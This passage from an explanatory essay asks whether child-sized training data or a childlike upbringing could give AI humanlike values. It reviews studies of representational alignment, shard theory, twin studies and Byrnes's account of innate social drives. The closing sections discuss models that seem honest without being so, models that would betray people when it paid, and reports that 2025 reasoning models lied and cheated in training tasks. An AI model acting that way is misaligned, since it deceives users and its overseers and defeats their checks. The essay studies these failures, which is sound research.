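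| Model | Training video | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly internet video, over 1.7 million hours | 52% |
| VideoMAE, a different method | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Online tutorials, 128 hours | 54% |

The child's video didn't help, but neither did more than 3,000 times as much video of other kinds. Every model scored close to chance, so the test can't show which data are better. Su and colleagues add that SAYCam contains far less than a child sees and doesn't record how the child moves. A model may not learn from a child's video what a child learns by pushing a cup and watching it fall.

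A single score for a whole video can also mislead. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, trained V-JEPA on BabyView and checked whether its errors were larger at the place and time of the impossible event. At one point early in training, this local score disagreed with the usual score on 43 of 150 pairs of videos. In 19 of those 43, the model passed the usual test even though its errors at the impossible event were smaller when they should have been larger. By the end of training, the model still scored near 50 percent on one older physics test and in the mid-50s on another.

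A different learner does much better with the same video. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on BabyView to predict a video frame from a tenth of that frame and a complete frame from a fraction of a second earlier. The earlier frame shows what everything looks like, so the network can use the visible pieces of the new one to infer what has moved. On short tests in which a hand pushes or lifts objects, it was nearly always right. V-JEPA 2 was also nearly always right after its usual training, but not after training on BabyView.

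This is a good reason not to blame the child's video for the earlier failures. When the researchers hid equal parts of both frames instead, performance on other visual tasks, such as tracking motion, got much worse, so the training objective matters a lot. But the physics test was also much easier than IntPhys2. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was, and the network could see where the hand would end up. The test didn't include objects that disappear from view, and keeping track of those would require more memory than the network has.

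### Why did blur and contrast work when a child's video didn't?

Aw and colleagues also trained their network on 132 hours of one child's video in chronological order. It did about as well as when the video was in random order. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that order mattered, but putting text in a childlike order hasn't reliably helped language models either.

A likely explanation is that a head camera records sharp video whatever the child's age. Showing a network the video in date order changes when it sees the kitchen and when it sees the park, but it can learn from texture the whole time. The developmental visual diet removed most of the texture from the early images. These images worked like telling examples, because a network that relied on fur to recognize cats would have done badly on them. The network therefore had to learn outlines first, and it kept relying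 on them after the texture came back.

If this is right, training data changes which rule a learner prefers when it makes one of the rival rules fail, and it isn't enough for the data to come from a child. For the rule about borrowing, the equivalent would be early training on scenes where nobody is around to object. A developer would have to think of such scenes, whereas infants' eyesight removes texture without anybody planning it. No head-camera study has tested whether anything in childhood makes the wrong rules about property fail in the same way.

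## Do humanlike representations make human values easier to learn?

Developmental training can help with values only if its effects on language and perception carry over to norms. A network that recognizes cats by their shape, as people do, could still learn the objection rule about borrowing. Most research on this step is about representational alignment, which is how far a model and people agree on which things are similar. Similarity matters because learners tend to extend a lesson to cases that seem like the ones in the lesson. If the abandoned scooter seems more like another child's toy than like the learner's own, the learner will probably leave it alone.

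### Which picture is the odd one out?

A neural network represents a picture as a long list of numbers, but nobody can read a comparable list from a person's brain. Researchers can still compare networks with people by finding out which pictures each treats as similar. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as texture and background colour.

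Researchers can also collect a similarity rating for every pair and check whether people and the model put the pairs in the same order. Here are some made-up ratings:

| Pair | People's rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and cat | 80 | 50 |
| Fox and starfish | 20 | 70 |
| Cat and starfish | 10 | 30 |

The model swaps the first two pairs, so their ranks each differ by 1. The rank correlation is

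$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{3 \times 8} = 0.5$$

where $d$ is the difference in rank for each pair and $n$ is the number of pairs. Identical orders would give 1, and unrelated orders would give about 0.

### Learning from a few examples

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, calculated how disagreement about similarity affects teaching. Suppose a teacher describes an unfamiliar animal by comparing it with familiar ones, for instance by saying that it is more like a fox than like a cat. If the student sees similarity differently, some of these statements will be false from the student's point of view. When teacher and student disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons, each statement conveys at most

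$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information, and the number of statements needed grows as $1/C$:

| Share of comparisons they disagree on | Statements needed, compared with perfect agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 times as many |
| 30% | 8.4 times as many |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 90% | 1.9 times as many |

The last row makes sense because a student who knew that the teacher's statements were nearly always backwards could reverse them. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predicted that networks with very high or very low alignment would learn from few examples better than networks with intermediate alignment.

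The researchers tested this with 491 image networks and more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The five networks that agreed most with people learned new categories far better than the five whose agreement was closest to average. The five that agreed least also tended to beat the average ones. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for each network's performance on its original task, so general ability alone didn't explain it. Agreement with people accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in how well networks learned from one example per category.

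The theory may not explain why the least humanlike networks did well, though. Its explanation works only if those networks disagree with people more than half the time, but Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared them with the average network instead of one that disagreed exactly half the time. The least humanlike networks may instead have had useful features that people lack. Either way, a learner doesn't need humanlike representations to learn quickly.

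The benefit also depended on what the pictures showed. Alignment measured on ordinary photographs predicted learning less well for pictures of clothing, and even less well for handwritten digits. If the benefit shrinks that much between kinds of picture, developers can't assume it will extend to concepts such as property.

### Tuning vision models to human judgments

Comparing existing networks can't show that alignment causes better learning, because the networks differ in many other ways. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, changed the alignment of particular networks in three steps:

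1. They adjusted a vision model's representations to match people's odd-one-out choices, including how uncertain people were about each choice.
2. The adjusted model then made millions of similar choices about a much larger collection of photographs.
3. They fine-tuned other networks to reproduce these choices.

Before the tuning, one network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, but afterwards it grouped them with other animals. When the three pictures came from very different categories, the original networks made the same choice as most people between 36 and 57 percent of the time, and the tuned ones between 66 and 69 percent. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others 62 percent of the time. The tuned networks were also more uncertain about the choices that people took longer to make.

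The tuned networks also did better in 32 of 40 tests in which they had to learn categories from one labelled picture of each. This is good evidence that humanlike representations can make human categories easier to teach, because the tests compared the same networks before and after tuning.

But the improvement came from human judgments rather than humanlike experience. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested networks trained on Ecoset, a collection of photographs intended to be more like what people see, and those networks matched human similarity judgments poorly. The developmental visual diet described in the last section made networks rely more on shape, but shape is only one part of how people judge similarity.

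### Fifty actions

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether humanlike representations also help with values. They began with a mathematical model of a learner that estimates how good a new action is from its similarity to actions it has already learned about:

$$\hat{y} = K_*^\top K^{-1} y$$

Here $y$ lists the scores of the actions the learner has been taught, $K$ contains the similarities among those actions, and $K_*$ contains their similarities to the new action. In a learner like this, the inductive bias comes mostly from the similarities.

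If there are two taught actions, both equally similar to the new one, the formula simplifies to

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c_*(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + c}$$

where $c_*$ is the new action's similarity to each taught action and $c$ is the similarity between those two. Say that a teacher scores stealing a coin and stealing sweets at −2 each, on a scale from −3 to 3. The new action is refusing to pay a taxi driver. With $c_* = 0.8$ and $c = 0.6$, the estimate is −2. A student who agrees about $c$ but puts $c_*$ at 0.5 gets −1.25, and so underestimates how bad it is to cheat the driver. A student who makes an equally large mistake about $c$, putting it at 0.3, gets −2.46, which is closer to the teacher's answer. So it matters more to see how new cases resemble the lesson than to see how the cases in the lesson resemble one another.

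Wynn and colleagues first checked this in more than 2,300 simulations with invented moral scores. Agents with less accurate similarities between actions earned less reward and chose more immoral actions. Below a certain level of alignment, they did worse than an agent that ignored similarity and learned about each action separately. But these simulations were bound to favour alignment, because the researchers calculated the correct similarities from the moral scores.

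The main experiment used real judgments about 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and buying a cup of coffee. The researchers adapted the actions from ETHICS, a collection of over 130,000 moral examples introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020). Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were, giving each of the 1,225 pairs more than 20 ratings. Another 200 scored the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, with 20 people for each quality.

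The agents got their similarities from 20 language models, including GPT-4 and some much simpler models that turn sentences into lists of numbers. These similarities stayed fixed throughout the experiment. Their correlation with people's ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4's was the highest. Each agent then did the following:

1. It spent 1,000 rounds learning about 25 of the actions. In each round, it had to choose one action from ten.
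2. It received a reward equal to people's average score for the chosen action, plus a little random noise. A score below 50 counted as a bad choice.
3. It used the reward to update its estimates for all the actions, relying on the similarities.
4. It then chose among the other 25 actions without any further learning.

The researchers repeated this 100 times for each language model. The table shows how strongly representational alignment correlated with the results. If alignment helps, the correlations should be positive for reward and negative for bad choices.

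| Quality | Reward, new actions | Bad choices, new actions | Reward while learning | Bad choices while learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | −0.69 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | −0.51 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | −0.56 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Social status | 0.55 | −0.66 | 0.13 | −0.19 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | −0.56 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | −0.58 | 0.24 | −0.20 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.29 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
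| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.34 | 0.15 | −0.18 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | −0.22 | 0.31 | −0.15 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 | −0.17 |

Representational alignment was associated with better choices among new actions for every quality except difficulty, which is hardly a value. As the theory predicted, similarities between new and old actions mattered more than similarities among the old ones.

The results during learning were much weaker. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, the better-aligned agents made more bad choices, which fits poorly with the claim that humanlike representations make learning safer. Wynn and colleagues explain that these agents chose more actions just below the cutoff of 50 but far fewer very bad ones. That would be a reasonable tradeoff, but counting bad choices doesn't measure how bad each one was.

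### How big is the effect?

Correlations don't show how much harm an agent would avoid. A control experiment gives a better idea, because it compared people's own similarity ratings with a deliberately silly alternative that treated actions as similar if their descriptions had about the same number of characters. For morality, the results were:

| Source of the similarities | Bad choices in 1,000 while learning | Average score on new actions | Bad choices in 1,000 on new actions |
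|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 38 | 71 | 18 |
| Length of description | 594 | 52 | 438 |

This is a very large difference, but nobody would build an agent that judged actions by the length of their descriptions. The gap between two real language models would normally be much smaller.

In another experiment, Wynn and colleagues mixed a growing share of people's similarity ratings into each language model's ratings. All the agents improved as that share rose. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations are.

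This is less clearly a case of general similarity carrying over to values. Someone who rates stealing a coin and cheating a taxi driver as similar may do so because both are wrong. If so, people's similarity ratings already contain much of the moral information the agent is supposed to learn, including about the 25 new actions. This might also explain why alignment didn't help with difficulty, since people probably pay little attention to difficulty when they judge whether two actions are alike.

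The effect was much weaker in whole language models. When nine of them played the game by reading the choices as text, alignment had a correlation of only 0.10 with reward and −0.16 with immoral choices. The models had little room to improve, because most averaged less than one immoral choice.

None of these experiments changed what a model was trained on. The researchers compared existing models or adjusted their similarities after training, so the results support the idea that humanlike representations help with learning human values but don't show that humanlike training data would produce such representations. The lessons also weren't designed to be ambiguous, so a high score doesn't show which rule an agent preferred when two fit the lessons.

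### Sharing concepts or knowing about them

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems and people need to align their concepts before they can align their values. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers shows how a difference in concepts can cause a mistake about values.

Suppose Alice prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she could only reach by cutting through an unlocked building. She doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, built a maze version of this story and tested two programs on it. One inferred only what Alice preferred. The other also considered what she thought the maze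 was like:

$$P(\text{preference, map} \mid \text{path}) \propto P(\text{path} \mid \text{preference, map})\,P(\text{preference, map})$$

The first program inferred with high confidence that she preferred the restaurant, even though its data also showed her going to the bakery in a maze where she could reach it without a shortcut. The second correctly inferred that she preferred the bakery. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70 percent got this case right, and at least 98 percent got each of the three easier cases right.

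This supports the claim that a machine has to understand people's concepts to learn their values. But the successful program didn't represent the maze as Alice did. It represented the shortcut and also the possibility that she didn't know about it. A machine could therefore learn people's values even if it had much more knowledge than they do and represented the world differently, as long as it had a good model of how they represent it. Training on only as much data as a child gets might even make it harder to build that model, because less data provides less evidence about what people believe.

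In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes a way to infer what people value in new situations that relies less on similarity. He is confident that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, even though he has never seen the stranger near one, because the stranger probably values other things, such as their health. Similarly, someone who wants to avoid the flu has a reason to want a vaccine. If having the flu is worth −100 to her and the vaccine lowers her risk from 15 to 5 percent, the vaccine is worth 10, ignoring any side effects.

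This approach could explain exceptions that similarity alone would miss. Taking a stranger's rope looks a lot like taking a stranger's scooter, but someone who knows that a swimmer is drowning, and that nearly everybody cares more about a life than a rope, will take the rope. To conclude the same, a machine needs to know what ropes can do and what people care about, and it might learn both from a lot of ordinary text. But De Font-Reaulx doesn't test the proposal in an experiment, and the machine would still have to learn people's basic values from somewhere.

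### Can brain recordings help?

Similarity ratings are an indirect measure of how people represent moral situations, so some researchers have tried using brain activity. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) used brain scans of people reading about accidental and intentional moral violations. They fine-tuned small language models to predict this brain activity, to answer moral questions from ETHICS, or both. They measured alignment by how well predictions based on a model's representations correlated with held-out brain activity.

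The fine-tuning did not noticeably increase alignment. In the best case, the largest model's correlation went from 0.271 to 0.273. Adding the brain recordings didn't consistently improve accuracy on the moral questions either. Another model, RoBERTa-large, averaged 80.6 percent with them and 79.0 percent without, but results varied so much between training runs that this difference means little.

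The models never became more humanlike by this measure, so the experiment can't show whether that would have helped. Karpov and colleagues think larger collections of recordings are necessary. The models were also small and already old in 2024.

### Moral questions after ten million words

All the models discussed so far in this section had ordinary training data. Only one study, *Mini Minds* (2023), appears to have trained language models from scratch on a child-sized dataset and then tested their moral judgment. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin trained two small models, Bebeshka and Zlata, on the 10-million-word corpus from the first BabyLM Challenge.

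Bebeshka and Zlata were tested on ETHICS, whose tasks include judging whether an excuse is reasonable and whether a character trait fits someone's behaviour. Bebeshka was fine-tuned on each task it took, while Zlata was given only 15 examples. The table compares their accuracy with the scores Hendrycks and colleagues reported for two larger models.

| Model | Justice | Duties | Virtues | Which event is more pleasant? | Everyday morality |
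|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bebeshka, 10 million words | 64.6% | 71.4% | 74.1% | 69.0% | not tested |
| Zlata, 10 million words | 50.7% | 49.6% | 72.0% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.7% | 60.3% | 53.0% | 79.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-3 | 15.2% | 15.9% | 18.2% | 73.7% | 73.3% |

The baby models appear to beat much larger ones on tests of justice, duties and virtues. Proskurina and colleagues suggest that training on short sentences, commands and speech to children may have prepared them for these tasks.

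But the comparison is almost certainly unfair. The first three tasks consist of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half of them right if the answers were evenly split. GPT-3 could hardly have scored 15 percent unless it was scored more strictly, probably by getting credit only when it answered every question in a related group correctly. If each group has four questions and mistakes are independent, RoBERTa-large's group score of 56.7 percent on justice means it answered about 87 percent of individual questions correctly, well above Bebeshka's 64.6 percent.

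The virtue scores are even weaker than they look, because a model that always answered "no" would be right about 80 percent of the time. In one example, Eric holds an elevator door for a man who is running towards it, and only one of the five possible traits (polite, rude, mad, shy and fearful) fits. Neither baby model reached 80 percent. On the other four tasks, Zlata scored close to chance.

Even with fair scoring, this wouldn't test whether childlike data makes value generalization more humanlike. Proskurina and colleagues didn't train the same networks on an equal amount of adult text, so they couldn't separate the effect of the data from that of the network. ETHICS also mostly tests whether a model knows the accepted answer, because Hendrycks and colleagues removed examples that people disagreed about.

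So no study has directly tested whether training on a child's data leads to humanlike values. Researchers could do this through controlled rearing, by training one copy of a network on childlike text and another on the same amount of adult text, then teaching both the twelve scenes about borrowing. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) already adapts experiments from developmental psychology to test models trained on childlike data on skills such as reasoning about categories and about what might have happened instead.

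Such small models might not understand the scenes well enough for the comparison to mean much. In "Baby Scale", models trained on real family conversations couldn't tell plausible everyday situations from implausible ones. A model like that might give the wrong answer about the scooter because it doesn't understand what an empty playground is, whichever rule it would otherwise have followed.

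## Is experience what gives children their values?

Even if a model trained on a perfect record of one childhood understood the twelve scenes about borrowing as well as any five-year-old, it might still take the scooter, because it could understand that the owner would be upset without caring. Children may get values from experience only because they are born ready to respond to it in a particular way. If so, the same experience could affect a machine completely differently.

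### A lever without a ship

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this objection with what he calls the detached lever fallacy, which he thinks people commit when they propose to make an AI kind by raising it in a loving family. The name comes from the plot of an old science fiction show he had heard about. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. They pry the lever that activates this power off the bridge and carry it home, and then their own ship can do the same. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it was connected to.

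People fall for the fallacy because a child's upbringing is visible and varies from home to home, while the machinery that responds to it is hidden and much the same in every child. Yudkowsky argues that responding to an upbringing takes more innate design than having a fixed character. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything an always-furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and a way for that sense to trigger fur growth. Similarly, a child who becomes kind when treated kindly needs the capacity for kindness and something that connects it to how people treat her. A happy childhood would not change the goal of an AI that only wanted to make paperclips.

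Children also don't just absorb whatever surrounds them. When they grow up among adults who communicate in a makeshift mixture of languages, they turn it into a language with a full grammar. Soviet schools and posters failed to produce selfless workers, and Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that no known childhood brings out that selflessness in people.

Part of this argument is out of date, because Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing an AI's responses line by line, whereas today's models acquire most of their behaviour in training. A flexible response also doesn't always need extra machinery. A program that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply any two except 6 and 13. A general learner might similarly pick up the values around it without a separate mechanism for each one. But a general ability to learn only guarantees that a system can learn what people value,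 not that it will come to value the same things.

### Do parents already know how to do this?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, points out that caregivers have always had an alignment problem. They have to raise intelligent, independent children who share their values but can revise them when the world changes. They mostly succeed, so she thinks AI researchers should study how they do it. She contrasts care with a bargain, in which each side trades off its own interests against the other's. A father looking after a helpless baby expects nothing in return and treats the baby's interests as part of his own.

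Alignment researchers disagree about how much parents' teaching shapes their children's values. Some think parents succeed in passing on values because they understand their children's inductive biases. For example, if a boy scowls as he agrees to clean his room, his mother can guess that he will do it today for a snack and stop once nobody checks. Critics reply that she also gave him half her genes and raised him in surroundings much like those she grew up in. They add that he copies adults even when they are paying him no attention, and that he would probably end up with values fairly similar to hers even if she never tried to teach him any.

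The mother's skill at reading her son depends on their similarity. She understands his scowl because she would scowl for the same reason. A developer who copied her methods would not gain the same understanding of a machine, which might agree cheerfully while learning exactly what the boy learned. Developers do have one advantage over parents, because they can choose what their learner finds rewarding.

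### A chess program grows up

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri argues that the upbringing of a sufficiently capable AI, meaning its training data and procedure, matters more than its transistors, its architecture or gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting a network's weights). He reasons that only a small share of possible minds work well, so those that do should have a lot in common. As evidence, he notes that accurate image networks tend to develop similar internal features, such as detectors for curves. He argues that values should be subject to the same pressure because they are built out of concepts, though people often accept the point about concepts and deny it about values.

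He even expects that octopuses would have had reasonably human values by the time they invented today's AI, because they would have needed computers, factories and a world economy, and therefore cooperation among huge numbers of octopuses. He concludes that alignment researchers should act like good parents and work out how to apply to AI the kinds of training that produce kind and wise people.

Viteri admits that his argument is missing a step, because a civilization devoted to paperclips might also cooperate very well. He also expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, so it could kill people and only later regret it. If the pressure toward good values comes that late, developers have little reason to rely on it.

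Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, replied with a counterexample. A robot wanders around a family's house until it finds a chess set, then spends ten years playing against itself and learning from the games. It has the same loving parents as any child in that house, but it learns only which chess positions are good. Viteri answered that this program fits the intuitive notion of an AI less well than GPT-4 does. Byrnes thought this made the argument circular, because if only a system with enough humanlike qualities counts as an AI, then the conclusion that a human upbringing would make it humanlike already assumes a lot about its design. Viteri replied that a simple definition of AI needn't mention human traits. He would call the chess program less of an AI because it could not cope in many environments.

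A learner that predicts what happens next learns more from the home than the chess program does, but it still doesn't learn what a child learns. Byrnes imagines a network that predicts the next moment of video from a living-room camera. It would learn when other people say "I'm hungry", whereas a child says it because she is hungry. If somebody gave the network a hunger signal of its own, it would learn to ignore the signal, because the signal wouldn't help it predict the video. Byrnes also cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, a grammatical language that deaf people developed without having learned one first. A network that only imitates would have had no grammatical language to imitate. Viteri thought networks could invent a language if they had to communicate to solve problems together, but that is an argument for interaction and goals more than for data.

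Finally, Byrnes asked what would happen if the AI were an exact copy of a sociopath's brain, raised in a normal family. Viteri agreed that it would grow up to be a sociopath. He then narrowed his claim to AI above some level of competence, but Byrnes pointed out that plenty of cruel people are highly competent. The examples of the chess program and the sociopath refute the idea that a good childhood would make any capable AI good, but they don't settle how much of a child's design a machine would need.

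### Learning values from simple rewards

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory implies that the answer might be "not very much". They propose that genes supply only crude rewards, for things like sweet tastes, and that people build everything else they value by learning from those rewards. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, explains the process with a friend's smile:

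1. A person tells a joke, and her friend smiles.
2. The smile activates her brain's reward system.
3. Her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke or to spend time with the friend.
4. In similar situations, those thoughts now have more influence on what she does.

Pope and Turner call a learned influence on decisions a shard. A child who has often found a friend's smiles rewarding develops a friendship shard, which affects her decisions when friends are around or on her mind. She ends up caring about the friend instead of the reward, and might well refuse a drug that offered the same reward without the friend.

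The theory's main argument for crude rewards is that genes can't attach fear directly to the concept of death, because each brain learns that concept for itself and stores it in a place nobody could predict from the genes. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that the same reasoning would prevent genes from building a heart or a retina. But the comparison doesn't work, because where a heart forms doesn't depend on learning. Genes can still influence abstract values indirectly, by making some experiences feel good and others bad.

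*Shard Theory*, a later comparison of the theory with psychology and neuroscience, accepts that context matters in learning, as it does in conditioning. It adds that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which could make values less tied to particular situations. People can also adopt a value after thinking about an argument, even if no smile or sweet taste rewards it at the time.

If Pope and Turner are right, a machine with a few simple rewards and the right experiences might develop something like human values. The host of the podcast AXRP (2023) asked Pope why they weren't trying to reproduce a human childhood. Pope answered that the usual training, first by prediction and then by reinforcement, is already much like what the brain does. He thought most changes to bring it closer would make little difference, and some would make AI less safe. A person can think about ethics for a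 while and adopt a completely different moral philosophy without any outward sign. Pope was glad that GPT-4 didn't work this way, and that its parameters changed only when developers trained it on inputs and outputs they could see. He also said his group lacked the computing power to run experiments anywhere near the scale of a brain.

### What can twins tell us?

Miller's main objection to shard theory comes from behaviour genetics, the study of how genetic differences contribute to psychological ones. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genetic differences found among people. If identical twins have a correlation of $r_I$ on some attitude and fraternal twins have a correlation of $r_F$, the simplest estimates are

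$$h^2 = 2(r_I - r_F), \qquad c^2 = 2r_F - r_I, \qquad e^2 = 1 - r_I$$

Heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the variation between people that goes with genetic differences. The share that goes with growing up in the same family is $c^2$, and $e^2$ covers everything else, including measurement error. For example, if an attitude had a correlation of 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins, heritability would be 40 percent, the family's share 10 percent and the rest 50 percent. The method assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the attitude. Adoption studies separate genetic influence from upbringing by checking whether children resemble their biological parents or the parents who raised them.

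In *The heritability of human values*, Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. Average heritability was 49 percent, and the shared family environment typically had a negligible effect. Researchers put the heritability of political values at about 40 percent and have found that prosocial behaviour, empathy, moral intuitions and sensitivity to injustice are also partly heritable. Byrnes told Viteri that sociopathy follows the same pattern and depends very little on how parents raise a child, leaving aside abuse and severe neglect.

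Miller took these findings as evidence against the idea that people learn their values from a few crude rewards, but commenters objected that heritability can't support that conclusion. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences, so it leaves out whatever everyone shares. Genes build human legs, yet the number of legs has very low heritability, because most people with fewer than two lost one through accident or illness. Similarly, if every child were born with the same drive to care about others, that drive would add nothing to heritability.

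Heritability estimates also leave out influences that everyone in a culture shares. Suppose that people in one country rate the acceptability of eating dog at 10 out of 100 on average, and people in another rate it at 60. Heritability could be 40 percent within each country even if culture explained the entire 50-point gap. Heritability can also include learning. If a baby's genes make him smile more, people will smile back more, and a twin study will count the effects of those extra smiles as genetic. A reply on behalf of shard theory accepted that genes might explain half of the variation in values. According to that reply, the theory is about how genes influence values and makes no strong prediction about how much.

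We can't learn much about a machine from these studies, because it has no genes and differs from people far more than they differ from one another. Training data could have an enormous effect on a network even if heritability in people is high. If heritability is low, a network might still need the drives that all children have. The studies are more useful as a warning against copying one especially good family. If ordinary differences between homes have little lasting effect on children's values, growing up in a particular home may not be what makes most children turn out decent.

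### Who writes the reward function?

Byrnes thinks that children's values depend on innate social drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his division of the brain into two systems. A learning subsystem starts out knowing very little and changes with experience, somewhat like an artificial neural network. A steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired, supplies the goals and rewards that guide the learning. In reinforcement learning terms, it contains the reward function, the rule that scores whatever happens. This function rewards eating when hungry and penalizes pain, and in most people it also responds to other people's feelings.

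Byrnes puts the most weight on two social rewards, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that someone else is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when others think well of us. It extends to imagined approval, so people can feel proud of doing the right thing when nobody is watching.

A rough calculation shows how this could affect the lesson about borrowing. Suppose riding somebody else's scooter adds 5 points of fun and a scolding subtracts 20. If $p$ is the chance of being scolded and $s$ is the discomfort from social drives, taking the scooter is worth $5 - 20p - s$. The numbers below are invented, with $s = 10$ for the learner that has social drives.

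| | Owner nearby ($p = 0.9$) | Empty playground ($p = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without social drives | −13 | 5 |
| Learner with social drives | −23 | −5 |

Both learners leave the scooter alone when its owner is nearby. The learner without social drives takes it when the playground is empty, so it has in effect adopted the objection rule. More scoldings would only teach it to predict more precisely when it will be scolded. Byrnes gives a similar example, in which a ruthless learner turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

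Watching well-behaved people wouldn't solve this. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, imagines someone without social drives who sees a man queuing for ice cream. The observer learns how to get ice cream, and perhaps what the man wants and believes, but has no reason to queue unless they want ice cream too. Most people who see the queue also feel some desire to fit in. Similarly, a learner without social drives could watch others be kind for a lifetime and understand kindness very well without wanting to be kind.

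Somebody would therefore have to write the machine's equivalent of social drives, and Byrnes says nobody knows how. The reward function has to respond to the owner's distress, but the machine's concept of distress is a pattern among a huge number of learned numbers, and programmers can't know in advance where it will be. Evolution faced the same difficulty, and Byrnes thinks it relied on simple innate detectors for things like faces and voices, which learning then extends. If a machine's detectors were too narrow, it might care about people as little as people care about bacteria, and if they were too broad, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

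The strengths of the drives matter too. A powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward might keep everybody permanently drugged and happy. One with only Approval Reward might learn to seem honest, which is often easier than being honest. Byrnes hopes that the right combination would avoid both problems, but he hasn't worked out what it is. He wouldn't want to copy human drives exactly, since they also lead to bloodlust and status-seeking.

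Experience still matters on this account. Human drives have only ever operated in human bodies and cultures, at human speed, and Byrnes warns that the same drives might produce different behaviour in a machine. A developer who had worked out the reward function might still need to provide something like a childhood, so Byrnes mainly objects to providing the childhood first and expecting it to supply the drives.

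### Can a model imitate its way to kindness?

Language models seem to be an exception, because many behave fairly kindly even though nobody gave them a drive to care about people. Byrnes accepts this, and he thinks the reason is that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. When the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. A person's brain can't do this, because predicting what somebody else will say means predicting sounds, whereas speaking requires sending commands to the mouth. People imitate others because they want to. They are more likely to take up skateboarding if somebody they admire does it, and less likely if somebody they despise does.

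A model trained on human text therefore doesn't need social drives to act as if it had them, since it imitates people who do. When people in the text are nice, they usually aren't hiding a plan to betray somebody, so Byrnes thinks the same is usually true of a model that imitates them. He estimates that about 99 percent of a language model's competence comes from imitation. To illustrate, he guesses that a model might have these chances of producing a difficult proof:

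| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | $10^{-50}$ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on people's or AI systems' ratings | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 30% |

Pretraining raises the chance by 47 factors of ten, and everything afterwards adds about two and a half more. By that count, pretraining supplies 95 percent of the improvement, a little less than his estimate. These figures are guesses, and the percentage depends largely on the starting value. The last stage also turns a model that nearly always fails into one that is often useful.

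For current models, Viteri has a point about training data. But a network that learns by imitation would not learn from a childhood what a child does. In the home with the camera, when the mother says "How are", the network learns to continue with "you doing, my sweet child?" It learns everybody's lines, including the toddler's when he grabs a toy. The child receives the mother's kindness when she speaks, while the network only learns to predict her words. If a developer wants a model to imitate good behaviour, it makes more sense to choose text about people who behave well than to reproduce what a child hears.

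### What happens when imitation is not enough?

Byrnes worries that later training will undo what a model gains from imitation. Developers reward a pretrained model for nice behaviour, but this training can't distinguish a model that is really nice from one that would betray people as soon as it benefited from doing so, because both behave the same way. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then rewards success however the model achieves it. He cites heavy users who said that the "reasoning" models of 2025 lied and cheated more than the previous generation, though these were impressions rather than a controlled comparison, and bugs in some early training tasks let models succeed by cheating. Better tasks should help, but Byrnes doesn't know whether they could eliminate the problem.

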